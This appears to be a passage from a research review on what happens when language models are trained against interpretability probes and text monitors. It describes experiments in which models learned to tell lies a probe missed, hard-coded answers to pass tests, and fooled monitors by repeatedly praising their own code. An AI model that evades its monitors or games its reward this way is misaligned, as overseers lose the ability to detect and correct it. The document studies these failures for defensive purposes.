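Nanda argued that retraining the probe throughout a run puts pressure on whether the concept can be probed at all, not only on one probe's direction. The simulation gives some support to this concern, but it was a single run of a toy model, and it deleted the feature outright, which is like applying an extremely strong penalty. In language models, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that harmfulness stayed readable by a linear probe even when the researchers updated the probe throughout training.

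Developers can also penalise the use of a concept instead of its presence. Suppose the behaviour in the two-number model depends on a·x + y, where a is a weight that training can change. A penalty on how much the output varies with x, such as λa², can bring a to zero while leaving x at 2. The behaviour disappears, but the probe still reads 2. Fel and colleagues call this reliance shaping. In their example, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender as long as its score doesn't depend on gender. A probe for gender would keep working but could not confirm the fix, because its reading would be the same whether or not the model used gender. As with a penalty on presence, training can still raise y if the task rewards the behaviour.

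### Yudkowsky's warning and Mowshowitz's rule

The two-number model supports Yudkowsky's warning in *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Because (0, 0) and (0, 2) satisfy the penalty equally, training can produce a real fix or a hidden fault. But Yudkowsky doesn't give the proportions of each, which can differ greatly between behaviours. His shorter version, that such training works against interpretability, is too strong as a general rule. If the task barely rewards the behaviour and hiding it from the probe is hard, the penalty can remove the behaviour and leave the probe working.

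Yudkowsky had much more capable systems in mind, and he goes on to say that people could not check all the possibilities such a system considers. A larger model may have more ways to represent the same concept, which would make c smaller. Fel and colleagues point to evidence that larger models represent abstract concepts in forms that are easier to read. That would help a developer find the concept, but it does not show that the concept's representation would stay the same under training pressure.

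The same essay argues that no known method can reliably give a system particular inner properties, because a loss function can act only on what can be observed. This limit still applies when the loss uses a probe that reads the inside of the model, because the loss acts only on the probe's reading. The two-number model shows how that reading can improve while the property it stands for does not.

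Mowshowitz's rule of training only on final outputs would forbid all four routes. He argues that developers use the technique for inspecting a model to find out that it is misbehaving, and that they will quickly lose that ability if they train on the technique. His argument applies most directly to a gradient through the probe, which can lower the reading without changing the text. It applies less well to a frozen copy, whose reward depends only on the output. The score then puts no direct pressure on the trained model's activations, though the developer can no longer use the probe as an independent judge of text.

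The rule has the advantage of not requiring estimates of k or c. A developer who makes an exception for a penalty that is easy to apply and seems harmless is assuming that removing the behaviour is easier than moving it, usually without having measured how hard either is.

Fel and colleagues reply that the failures Mowshowitz predicts do occur, but in forms researchers can study and detect. A retrained linear probe can find a concept that has moved to a new direction, and a nonlinear probe can find one that has become nonlinear. They accept that other forms may exist and that nobody has yet shown whether their mostly favourable results hold for the largest models.

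Their reply also depends on having labels, because retraining a probe requires examples already sorted into good and bad by another method. This is feasible for harmful answers, which people can read and judge. It is much harder when a model conceals its aims, because the developer may have no confirmed examples of concealment. Mowshowitz's rule is most persuasive for behaviours that are hard to label.

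The post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* suggests that the danger of training against detection tools comes from repetition. In its scenario, developers alternate between training that removes any bad behaviour their tools detect and training that improves the model's capabilities. Each round of capability training creates new bad behaviours, and the other training removes only those the tools detect, so after many rounds the remaining bad behaviours are ones the tools miss. The post proposes training against the tools only once, with no capability training afterwards.

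In the two-number model, this amounts to applying the penalty when k is zero. Gradient descent from (2, 0) would then lower x without raising y. But the proposal would not remove behaviour that was already in y before the penalty began. Keeping k at zero may also be hard in practice. Developers often add a term that holds a model's outputs close to those of an earlier version, so that the penalty does not damage its other abilities. If the earlier version showed the bad behaviour on the same prompts, that term rewards keeping it.

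### Not fighting gradient descent

In Goodfire's essay, McGrath proposes to avoid opposing what the data teach. His example is a set of texts in which a model solves arithmetic problems while talking like a pirate. Training on them would improve the model's arithmetic and also make it talk like a pirate. A developer can detect both effects by measuring how closely the gradient aligns with the direction of each feature in a sparse autoencoder. McGrath says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because training on the texts still rewards pirate speech, and the model finds another way to produce it.

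In the formula for the linear network, deleting a direction leaves β unchanged, so the feature returns. The methods that McGrath prefers reduce the training benefit of learning the behaviour. Steering during training does this by supplying the pirate style from outside. In the two-number model, this lowers k, whereas a larger penalty only raises λ.

This principle is hard to test if people can tell only afterwards whether a method was fighting gradient descent. McGrath reports that some ways of modifying the gradient have held up in Goodfire's experiments "so far", but the model might still get around them in a longer run. To make a prediction before training against a concept, a developer could measure how much the task loss rises when the model has to do without it. A large rise would suggest that the behaviour will come back in another form, and a small one would suggest that a penalty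 has a fair chance of removing it. The method also depends on how completely the features describe the gradient. If part of the pirate style lies outside them, the model can go on learning that part, and the developer's tools won't show it.

Nanda makes the same comparison from the detector's side when he argues that gradient descent takes the path of least resistance. In the two-number model, his condition for using a detector in training is c > k, a much weaker requirement than the prohibition implies. But k is large when honest attempts rarely succeed and cheating nearly always does, and then even a good detector may not be robust enough.

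A developer can't tell from the argument which side of the bar a particular run is on. A low reading from the guiding detector doesn't show which, because the reading is low on both sides. The path can also change partway through, as in the 68-step example, where the behaviour weakened for 39 steps and then returned.

### Putting beliefs out of reach

Byrnes's exception covers systems designed differently from today's language models. In these systems, rewards change desires but can't directly rewrite the beliefs that the detector reads. He simplifies desires to a function that scores how good a thought or plan is, and rewards adjust only that function.

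A person can feel pleased when they learn that a distant friend is happy. Byrnes thinks this happens because the brain reads its own beliefs and produces a reward based on them. If rewards could also change those beliefs directly, the easiest way to feel pleased would be to believe that the friend was happy regardless of the evidence.

In the two-number model, Byrnes's design would place x among the beliefs, where the penalty couldn't lower it directly. The reward could only change what the model does with x. A frozen copy gives similar protection because the reward can't change the activations that the probe reads. But a frozen copy never learns anything new, unlike the beliefs in Byrnes's design, which would keep improving through prediction. Language models use the same weights for both prediction and choice. For them, one suggestion in the discussion of his essay was to apply updates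 from interpretability only to the weights responsible for desires, but nobody has shown that a competitive model's weights divide up this way.

Byrnes later added a correction that weakens the defence. Suppose a system's beliefs already include two plans for deceiving people, only one of which sets off the detector. The reward can't create the other plan, but if the system happens to try it, the system avoids the penalty and becomes more likely to use that plan again. A partial version might also earn a partial reward, so the system could work its way towards the full one. With a frozen copy, the model may likewise come across wording that the probe scores too low and then use it more often. Both designs protect the activations that the detector reads, but neither stops the reward from reinforcing behaviour that the detector already misses.

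## Experiments that train on a probe and then test it

Before large language models existed, fairness researchers had already found that a detector used to train a fix can wrongly indicate that the fix worked. A network that rates job applicants should not use their race, so researchers tried to train race out of the network's activations. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on small networks that judged the sentiment of tweets. They tried to hide whether a tweet was in African-American or Standard American English, which they used as a proxy for the author's race. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the dialect from the sentiment network's activations, while training the sentiment network to produce activations that made the adversary fail.

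The adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy on data where guessing gives 50%, which suggested that the information was gone. Elazar and Goldberg then stopped training the sentiment network and fitted a new classifier of the same design to its activations. The new classifier reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. For networks trained without an adversary, the figure was 64.5%, so the method had removed some of the information. Tripling the adversary's weight in the loss made the removal less effective, and a new classifier reached 60.2%. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that developers should not trust the adversary's score without checking it against a separately trained classifier.

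### Toxicity in a small model

Wehner and Fritz applied their two methods to Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. They used a version without alignment training because the chat version rarely writes anything toxic. The model replied to toxic comments from online discussions, and a text classifier built on RoBERTa, an earlier language model, scored each reply from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. They fitted each probe to the activations for 500 replies labelled this way.

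For preference training, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. The reply the probe scored lowest became the preferred one, and the reply it scored highest became the rejected one. Other runs ranked the replies by the average score of ten probes, or by the RoBERTa classifier alone.

Penalised fine-tuning had the more modest aim of letting a model learn from toxic text without becoming more toxic. Wehner and Fritz trained the model to predict 10,000 toxic comments, with a loss that included the probe's estimate that the text was toxic. After each run, they measured the AUROC of the guiding probes, held-out probes fitted to the original model on other data, and retrained probes fitted to the fine-tuned model.

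| Training | Toxic replies | Guiding probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 (unused) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
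| Fine-tuning, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic replies to 22% or 23% of prompts. Preference training with one probe cut this to 14%, and that probe still ranked toxic replies above harmless ones almost perfectly. Surprisingly, training with the text classifier instead of a probe made probes worse at detecting toxic replies than training with a probe did. Even a new probe fitted to the classifier-trained model scored only 0.770, compared with 0.926 after training with one probe.

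Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on a probe's scores encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. But the loss has the same form whether the scores come from a probe or another detector, and it receives only pairs of texts, so any difference would have to come from which pairs the scores select. A probe's scores may select pairs that differ strongly along the probe's own direction, and training on those pairs might keep that direction prominent.

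The low AUROC could also reflect worse labels, with no damage to the activations. The researchers used RoBERTa to label replies as toxic or harmless when they calculated every AUROC. If training on RoBERTa's preferences taught the model toxic wording that RoBERTa underrates, those replies would be labeled "harmless", and a probe that correctly scored them as toxic would get a lower AUROC. The 11% toxicity rate has the same weakness, because in that run RoBERTa was both the detector that guided the fix and the one used to check whether it had worked.

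Chance may also explain some of the gap. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with one random seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, and they warn that the results are noisy. If the AUROCs were computed from the same 100 replies, only 11 of those replies were toxic after classifier training, so a gap as large as the one between 0.770 and 0.926 could arise by chance.

The penalty had little effect on behaviour. The difference between 38% and 35% is three replies in 100, and a separate comparison of settings gave 40% and 37%. Both gaps are too small to establish an effect. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000 gave toxicity rates of 37%, 36%, 32% and 34%, with no steady improvement. One likely reason is that the penalty acted on the model's activations while it processed other people's comments, whereas the toxicity rate measured the model's own replies.

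The guiding probe lost some accuracy under the penalty. Its AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 for the same kind of probe after ordinary fine-tuning, while a retrained probe reached 0.973. This pattern is expected when a gradient moves activations away from one probe's direction but leaves the information readable along another. Wehner and Fritz believe that toxic replies mostly kept their place in the ranking while all the scores fell, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. This would be more evasion, in which bad cases score below an old threshold, than degradation, in which the probe gets worse at telling good from bad. AUROC does not measure how many toxic replies would have scored below the old threshold.

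### Lie detectors that produced honesty or evasion

Preference training gave the small Gemma model no reward for toxic replies. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a harder case, in which a lie earns more reward than the truth if the detector misses it. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an internal log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. A finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and one answer admits the incident while the other denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if information in the prompt directly contradicts it.

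The researchers fitted a linear probe to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. The set-up imitates a company whose cheap reviewers prefer pleasing lies. If the probe flags an answer, an expensive reviewer checks it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. Simulated reviewers chose between a truthful answer and a lie with odds based on these points, so they preferred an undetected lie about 73% of the time.

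Cundy and Gleave used these labels in two training methods. Direct preference optimisation trained the model on the fixed pairs of answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the reviewers' choices scored them. The probe did not read the activations of the model being trained in either method. GPT-4o judged whether the final models' answers were deceptive, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

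With GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended heavily on the probe's recall during labelling. It lied in 8% of its answers at 95% recall and in 93% at 57% recall, with an abrupt change somewhere between 60% and 75%. With direct preference optimisation, deception rose gradually as recall fell but stayed below 25% at realistic recall levels. One model trained this way at 82% recall lied in 15% of its answers. The original Llama model had lied in about 22%, often in response to prompts in which someone was forcing the assistant to lie.

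A single probe with an AUROC of 0.993 could produce both outcomes, because its recall depended on the threshold. Recall was about 68% when the researchers allowed one false alarm in 1,000 truthful answers, and about 91% when they allowed one in 100. Reviewing each false alarm is expensive, so a company has a financial reason to choose the stricter threshold, even though training with it is more likely to produce a model that lies.

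The scores also show that the models learned to tell lies the probe was likely to miss. If the probe's misses were random, a lie would earn 2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r points on average, where r is recall. Lying would then earn more than the 1 point for telling the truth only if recall were below one third. But GRPO produced mostly deceptive models at a recall of about two thirds.

A penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model limited this search. At about 70% recall, the model told undetected lies around 90% of the time with a weak penalty, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. With the weakest penalty, every answer followed a template that began with a note of caution and the words "Initial reports suggest". At about 90% recall, the penalty mattered much less. The penalty protected against deception because the earlier version was mostly honest, so a developer whose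 starting model already lies can't count on the same benefit.

Models trained with direct preference optimisation may have stayed honest because it was a weaker optimiser. Cundy and Gleave point out that a model learning from fixed pairs cannot try several wordings and find out which ones get past the detector. They also made the reward model more informative by training it on the actual point values instead of the reviewers' choices. GRPO then needed a detector recall above roughly 75% to produce honest models, up from about 60%. A more capable model, or anything else that helps the training process learn the detector's blind spots, could raise the required recall further.

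Suppose a developer checked these models with the same probe, at the threshold used for labelling. The lying GRPO models evaded it almost every time, so a low flag count would be about as likely from the model that lies in 93% of answers as from the one that lies in 8% (a likelihood ratio near 1).

The scores contained more information than the flags. Many of the lies scored below the threshold but well above typical truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. However, the mostly honest model from direct preference optimisation also had raised scores, though 85% of its answers were truthful. Raised scores would give a developer reason to investigate, but the developer would still need to read some answers to find out whether the model was mostly honest.

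Cundy and Gleave also tried dropping the expensive reviewer and treating every flagged answer as a lie, which would save 48,600 reviews in a typical case. In preliminary runs, the results were similar to the main experiment until recall passed 90%, when deception began to rise again. At such high recall the probe flags many truthful answers, and the reward model may learn which features the probe responds to when those answers are punished. In the main experiment, human review had kept that information out of the labels.

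### Correcting invented facts with a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues studied invented facts in Gemma 3 12B, a setting where a false claim had no built-in advantage over a true one. To collect labels, they first had Gemma write several long answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro then picked out about five million checkable claims and looked each one up on the web twice. The researchers treated a claim as undecided if the two checks disagreed. Overall, 65% of the claims were supported, 23% were not, and the rest were undecided.

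They used these labels to train two monitoring probes. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates whether the claim is invented. Gemma then responded to the unsupported claims by standing by them, correcting them or retracting them, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. They used the grades to train two reward probes, one for corrections and one for retractions. Before reinforcement learning, only about 15% of Gemma's attempted corrections fixed the error.

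During reinforcement learning, the monitoring probes flagged claims in the model's new answers, and the model made 32 attempts to deal with each flagged claim. The original Gemma first checked whether an attempt was readable and specific, and the matching reward probe then scored it on the frozen copy. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 and added a term that steered the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Training ran for 360 steps, with 32,768 attempts per step.

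The reward depended only on how the model handled flagged claims, not on whether its original answer was true, so any drop in the number of invented facts in ordinary answers was a side effect.

#### What makes up the 58%

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 new questions, again using Gemini to identify and check the claims. The 58% reduction comes from the average number of unsupported claims per answer.

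| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Share of the original removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Corrections written into the answer as it goes | 9.6 | 35% |
| Errors that the corrections resolve, less new ones | 7.4 | 13% |

The largest part comes from placing corrections in the text while the model is still writing. An early correction stops later claims from building on the error and may make the model more careful. Much of this needs no training. When the original Gemma wrote its own corrections into its answers, the count fell by about a quarter, from 17.5 to 13.0.

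In the last stage, the corrections and retractions resolved about 3.1 errors per answer. But the monitoring probes also wrongly flagged about 0.9 correct claims per answer, and the trained model changed or withdrew nearly all of them. Before training, it had stood by 29% to 44% of such claims. The reward gave no points for standing by a claim, so the model stopped doing it. In one answer, it said it knew of no case called *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case that the question was about, and then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written. About 3% of answers went wrong this way.

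Only the 10% reflects a change in the model that would remain if a developer switched the probes off. It was consistent across three random seeds. The model averaged 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so it did not achieve the 10% by making fewer claims. Gemini showed no clear preference between the two models' answers, choosing the trained model's 50.9% of the time.

#### Whether the probes still worked

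The monitoring probes, run on the trained model's own activations, detected 61% of unsupported claims when the corrections were kept out of the answer and 56% when they were written into it. They missed about four in ten, which limits what a developer could conclude from a low flag count.

Training caused little of that weakness. Prasad and colleagues also report results for the original model at the same threshold, with the same probe selecting the passages, and its recall was about 62% in both settings. With corrections kept out, recall therefore fell by only about one point after training. The number of flags the probes raised per answer fell by 10.4%, from about 12.1 before training to 10.8 afterwards. Gemini's count of unsupported claims fell by 10.0%, so a developer who relied on the flags alone would have estimated the improvement almost exactly.

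The probes were less accurate when corrections were added to the text. In that case, training reduced flags by 31% but unsupported claims by only 25%, so the drop in flags somewhat overstated the improvement. This may be because the corrections mainly prevented the kinds of error that the probes detect best.

These figures concern the monitoring probes, which selected the claims to work on but never supplied the reward. The researchers tested the reward probes in a separate transfer test. The trained model made 32 attempts at each flagged claim, and the system picked the attempt with the highest probe score among those of the more common response type. The researchers compared picks based on the trained model's activations with picks based on the original model's. Gemini judged about 55% of the picks successful in both cases. The paper describes this as a test on one seed, but its detailed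 results list three, and all three agree.

The result supports dropping the frozen copy after training, but it is weaker evidence that training did not degrade the probes. All the attempts compared came from the same model and concerned the same claim, so if training had lowered every score equally, the same attempt would still have won. And if the model had learned wording that fools the probe, that wording could have had the same advantage with either set of activations.

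The test also could not easily detect a decline in the probe's ability to rank attempts. A single attempt by the trained model succeeded about 52% of the time, so choosing among 32 attempts added only three percentage points. The same procedure had raised the original model's success rate from 17% to 31%. If the probe had lost all ability to rank the trained model's attempts, the overall success rate might therefore have fallen by only a few points. The share of full corrections is a slightly better test, because selection raised it from about 17% to 23%. That gain was also the same with either set of activations.

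In a separate account of the work, Prasad and colleagues call the transfer result "only a first data point". They also write that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations. The experiment cannot establish this, because with the frozen copy, changing representations alone earned no reward. To compare the two, the researchers would need to repeat the training with a reward based on the trained model's own activations.

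### Comparing the routes and the sources of truth

| Experiment | How scores affected training | Source of truth for the result | Guiding detector afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and Goldberg | Gradient, with the detector retrained throughout | Labels inferred from authors' locations and words | At chance, while a new classifier reached 56% |
| Wehner and Fritz, penalty | Gradient through fixed probes | RoBERTa, which also labelled the probes' data | AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 |
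| Wehner and Fritz, preferences | Pairs ranked in advance | RoBERTa, which also labelled the probes' data | AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Cundy and Gleave | Labels for fixed pairs or for a reward model | GPT-4o, separate from the probe | Missed nearly all lies by the evading models |
| Prasad and colleagues | Reward from a frozen copy | Gemini, which also labelled the probes' data | Chose equally good attempts from old or new activations |

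Reading activations from a frozen model does not by itself stop the trained model from learning to fool the probe. Cundy and Gleave's probe read only the original model's activations, much like the frozen copy in the hallucination study, and GRPO still produced a model that lied in 93% of its answers. It got past the probe through wording alone. The two studies differed in how they rewarded the bad behaviour. In Cundy and Gleave's study, an undetected lie earned twice as much reward as the truth, so the model had a strong incentive to find one. In the hallucination study, a false correction that fooled the reward probe could earn as much as a true one, but no more. The model could still have drifted towards convincing falsehoods if they were easier to write.

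Training on fixed preference pairs caused little evasion in the two studies that used them. This is encouraging for developers who can accept gentler training, but neither study tested repeated rounds of sampling and ranking new answers.

Wong and colleagues computed their probe penalty from the trained model's own activations and ran each experiment ten times. On programming problems, the models first found ways to cheat that the probe already missed, and their activations shifted only later. In a biography-writing task, their probe for invented facts had 68% recall on its training data but only about 30% on the cases that arose during reinforcement learning. This drop is far larger than the one-point fall in the hallucination study, but the two are not directly comparable, because Wong and colleagues trained against the probe whose recall they measured and some of their drop would probably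 have appeared on any new kind of text.

The experiments also differ in how reliable their measures of success are. Elazar and Goldberg used labels attached to fixed tweets, so training could not make the labels less accurate, and the new classifier's success is hard to explain away. But they measured whether information about race was present, not whether the network used it. Cundy and Gleave measured behaviour, and GPT-4o had the facts it needed in the prompt. It disagreed with people in 9% of cases, which could obscure the difference between models that lie in 8% and 15% of answers, but not between 8% and 93%.

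In the other two studies, one model supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the result. Suppose Gemini labels true claims about obscure court cases as invented. The monitoring probes learn to flag those claims, the reward probes learn to reward retracting them, and the trained model makes them less often. Gemini then counts the change as a reduction in invented facts. The probes' flags would match Gemini's count just as closely despite this error, because the probes learned from Gemini's labels.

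Prasad and colleagues partly addressed this by checking more than 500 examples by hand with their own web searches, but they give no error rate. That rate matters because the effect is small. The trained model's 10% improvement amounts to about 1.8 out of 63 claims in each answer, so different verdicts from Gemini on about three claims in every hundred would be enough to produce it.

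## Whether held-out detectors stay independent

If training may have made the guiding detector unreliable, a developer can check the fix with a different one. In Goodfire's essay of February 2026, Tom McGrath suggests dividing interpretability tools by how much computation they need. A tool that steers training runs on every example, so it has to be fast, and he would use sparse autoencoders and similar methods there. Developers need to examine a finished model thoroughly only once, so they can use slower tools for the test. For that, he would reserve activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model with interpretability tools.

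McGrath acknowledges that two tools can need different amounts of compute and still fail on the same cases. Many current tools assume superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Training could push a concept into a form that doesn't fit this assumption, and every tool that relies on superposition might then miss it. McGrath hopes that more flexible tools, such as oracles, will be better at detecting such concepts, so he would reserve them for testing. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and wants extensive tests before anyone uses them on a leading model.

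Nanda replied more hopefully to Schoen that other tools may still work after one has broken. But he treats this as an open question, and has written that he does not know whether training against a probe would also break an activation oracle.

Training an oracle on a model can also make it worse at detecting what that model hides. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers trained models to use a secret word internally, such as "moon", without disclosing it. They then trained oracles on those models' activations. An oracle trained on a model hiding "moon" often became worse at reporting "moon" but could still report the words other models were hiding. A developer might want to retrain an oracle after a fix so that it keeps up with the changed model. If the unwanted concept is still present throughout the activations, the oracle could learn to ignore that concept.

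A held-out detector can also be less reliable after training than its usual error rates suggest. Suppose 90% of fixed models and 10% of unfixed ones normally pass it, a likelihood ratio of 9. After training against another detector, a model that is still unfixed is probably one that the guiding detector misses. If 80% of such models also pass the held-out detector, the ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, and a pass is almost no evidence of a fix, even though nobody trained against that detector. The two detectors may have missed the same problems from the start, or training against one may have made the other worse.

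### Spillover from answers to reasoning

Researchers first saw the second problem in models that reason in text before they answer. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) found that penalising something in a model's final output can also suppress it in the chain of thought, even when the penalty doesn't apply there. They call this feedback spillover. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, praised the work in a comment but gave reasons for caution. He said the cheating in the experiment probably needed little or no reasoning, so the model could drop it from the text without performing worse, and that with only one task the model could learn very specific tricks.

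As described earlier, a model's habit of writing safe-looking answers can spread to its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies another way that reasoning can come to look safe. Because the answer depends on the reasoning before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely. Episodes with such reasoning therefore earn more reward, and reinforcement learning strengthens everything the model wrote in them, including the reasoning. In two of three settings, the paper's two countermeasures kept the reasoning easier to monitor without hurting performance.

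The guiding signal and the held-out signal were both text in these experiments. McGrath's proposal depends on whether spillover also occurs between different kinds of detector.

### The Aether experiment

The most direct test is *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against* (2026) by Joey Yudelson of Aether Research, an AI safety organisation whose posts appear on LessWrong's *Aether* page. Yudelson trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on short programming problems. The reward depended on a public test that the model could satisfy by hard-coding the expected answer instead of solving the problem. Each run also penalised the score of one detector:

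reward = pass − λ × suspicion

Here "pass" is 1 or 0 and "suspicion" runs from 0 to 1. Depending on the run, λ was fixed at 1, fixed at 0.5, or raised steadily from 0 to 1. A small length penalty gave hard-coding a further slight advantage, because hard-coded answers are shorter.

Models that stayed honest levelled off at a score of about 60%, so honest code gets an average reward of about 0.6 if its suspicion score is near zero. A hard-coded answer gets 1 − λ × suspicion. On an average problem, the hard-coded answer therefore gets the higher reward when its suspicion score is below 0.4 with λ at 1, or below 0.8 with λ at 0.5. The set-up deliberately makes cheating tempting, and is closer to Cundy and Gleave's, where lies were rewarded, than to the hallucination study.

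Four of the six detectors were text monitors, in which a language model reads the trained model's text and rates how suspicious it is from 0 to 10. Yudelson used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 as a weak monitor (AUROC of 0.9 on example hacks) and DeepSeek-chat as a strong one (0.99). One version of each monitor read only the output, and another also read the chain of thought. The other two were linear probes. One was fitted to human-written honest and cheating solutions to the same problems, and the other was a deception probe from outside the coding task.

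Yudelson computed probe scores by giving a frozen copy of the original model the trained model's text, followed by a question about whether it had been reward hacking. Any drop in a probe's accuracy during a run therefore came from changes in what the trained model wrote, not from changes in its activations.

### Measuring the gap with d′

To measure how well a detector separates hacks from honest code, the study uses d′ ("d-prime"), a quantity from signal detection theory. It is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

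d′ = (mean score of hacks − mean score of honest code) / σ

where σ is the spread of scores within each group. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread. The difference between a random hack's score and a random honest one's then has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, both in units of σ. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

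where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Under the same assumptions, d′ also determines how many hacks a developer would catch at any given false positive rate.

| d′ | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 0.996 | 98% |
| 3.3 | 0.99 | 95% |
| 1.8 | 0.90 | 56% |
| 1.25 | 0.81 | 35% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 5% |

Yudelson counts a detector as evaded if its average score for hacks has fallen, and as degraded if d′ has fallen. If honest code's scores rise towards those of the hacks, the detector is degraded but not evaded.

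### Spillover in both directions

Most detectors degraded slightly even in control runs, where the reward included no detector penalty. This was probably because the model hacked more as training went on and its text drifted away from the original examples. Yudelson subtracted this degradation from the results of the other runs. The degradation averages include only runs in which the model hacked more than 10% of the time at some point, so they measure how well held-out detectors work once a model has begun to cheat, not how often penalising a detector leads to cheating.

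Training against the weak text monitors degraded the probes. Training against a probe degraded all the text monitors quite strongly, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe, though the error bars were wide. Wording that lowers a probe's score on a frozen copy of the model can also confuse a monitor that reads the text, which may explain the second result.

Evasion spread less evenly. A model that learned to evade one version of the weak monitor usually evaded the other too. Training against text monitors made hacks slightly harder for the probes to detect. The reverse also seemed possible but less common, and the uncertainty was again large.

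Results were better with the strong monitor, which was very hard to evade. The model began hacking only when the penalty was very low. Training against this monitor even made most of the other detectors better at separating hacks from honest code. This may be because disguising a hack helps little when the monitor can still detect it, so the remaining hacks are blatant. Using a strong detector to guide training might therefore keep the held-out detectors reliable, whereas using a weak one teaches the model tricks that also work against other detectors.

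Yudelson also estimated how much a held-out detector's score falls when the guiding detector's score falls. A slope of 0.11, for example, means that if the guiding detector's average score for hacks falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the held-out detector's falls from 0.80 to 0.789. The slope from the strong monitor to the weak one was around 1 or higher, so when the strong monitor's score for hacks fell, the weak monitor's fell by about as much or more. The evidence for this is thin, because few hacks evaded the strong monitor, and those that did often scored 0.9 instead of 1.0. Evasion was more strongly linked across detectors than degradation was, which suggests that a held-out detector may often remain useful if the developer resets its threshold after training.

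### When honest code looks suspicious

A detector can be fooled even when it reads both the chain of thought and the output. In one run, Yudelson trained the model against the weak monitor that read both, and the model learned to state hundreds of times that its code was perfect and excellent. This fooled the weak monitors, whose average score for hacks fell to zero.

The strong monitor, which nobody had trained against, kept giving hacks high scores. But the model used the same boasting when its code was correct, and the strong monitor began to rate that code as suspicious too. For the version that read the chain of thought as well as the output, d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810.

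A developer who kept the old threshold would see many flags on honest code. These wouldn't falsely reassure the developer, and they would probably prompt someone to read the answers. The danger is that the developer might decide the monitor has become oversensitive and raise the threshold until it flags only 5% of honest answers. By the normal approximation, the monitor would then catch about 35% of hacks, compared with 98% before training.

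By the end of the run, both probes gave high scores to hacks and honest code alike, so neither could tell them apart. Yudelson suggests the model may have been thinking about reward hacking all the time, even when it solved the problem honestly. A probe reading the trained model's own activations might have done better if those activations still differed between hacks and honest answers, or worse if training had shifted them.

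Another experiment on the same family of programming problems is more encouraging for probes. In *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, researchers trained open models on the task reward together with a monitor's score, and the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating. Linear probes on the activations during that reasoning still had high recall. The result was the same in a second task where cheating was the only way to earn reward. This supports keeping a probe in reserve when a text monitor guides training. But the false positive rate on the trained model's honest answers matters as much as recall, because the probes in Yudelson's run would have flagged nearly all the honest code along with nearly every hack.

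*RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) also found mixed results in stress tests that directly rewarded the model for evading monitors. Some monitors were fragile, including ones the model had never trained against, while others were robust.

Yudelson warns against relying on any single number from the Aether study, which covers one starting model trained a few dozen times in one environment. Some results remain unexplained. For instance, the guiding detector sometimes degraded less than the detectors held out from training. The study also did not retrain any probes. It does show that a detector can lose accuracy even when it is held out from training. Yudelson thinks that developers who train on text monitors and test with probes, or the other way round, will often be fine, but should have evidence or a theoretical reason to expect the held-out detector to stay accurate. Before the experiments,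 the researchers could not have predicted even whether training on one kind of detector would help or harm the other.

### What two detectors can have in common

No one yet has a tested rule for predicting which detectors will degrade together. Yudelson thinks it's plausible that detectors that miss the same behaviours are also more likely to fail together under training. If so, looking at how two detectors were built could give a developer some indication, before training, of whether they will fail together.

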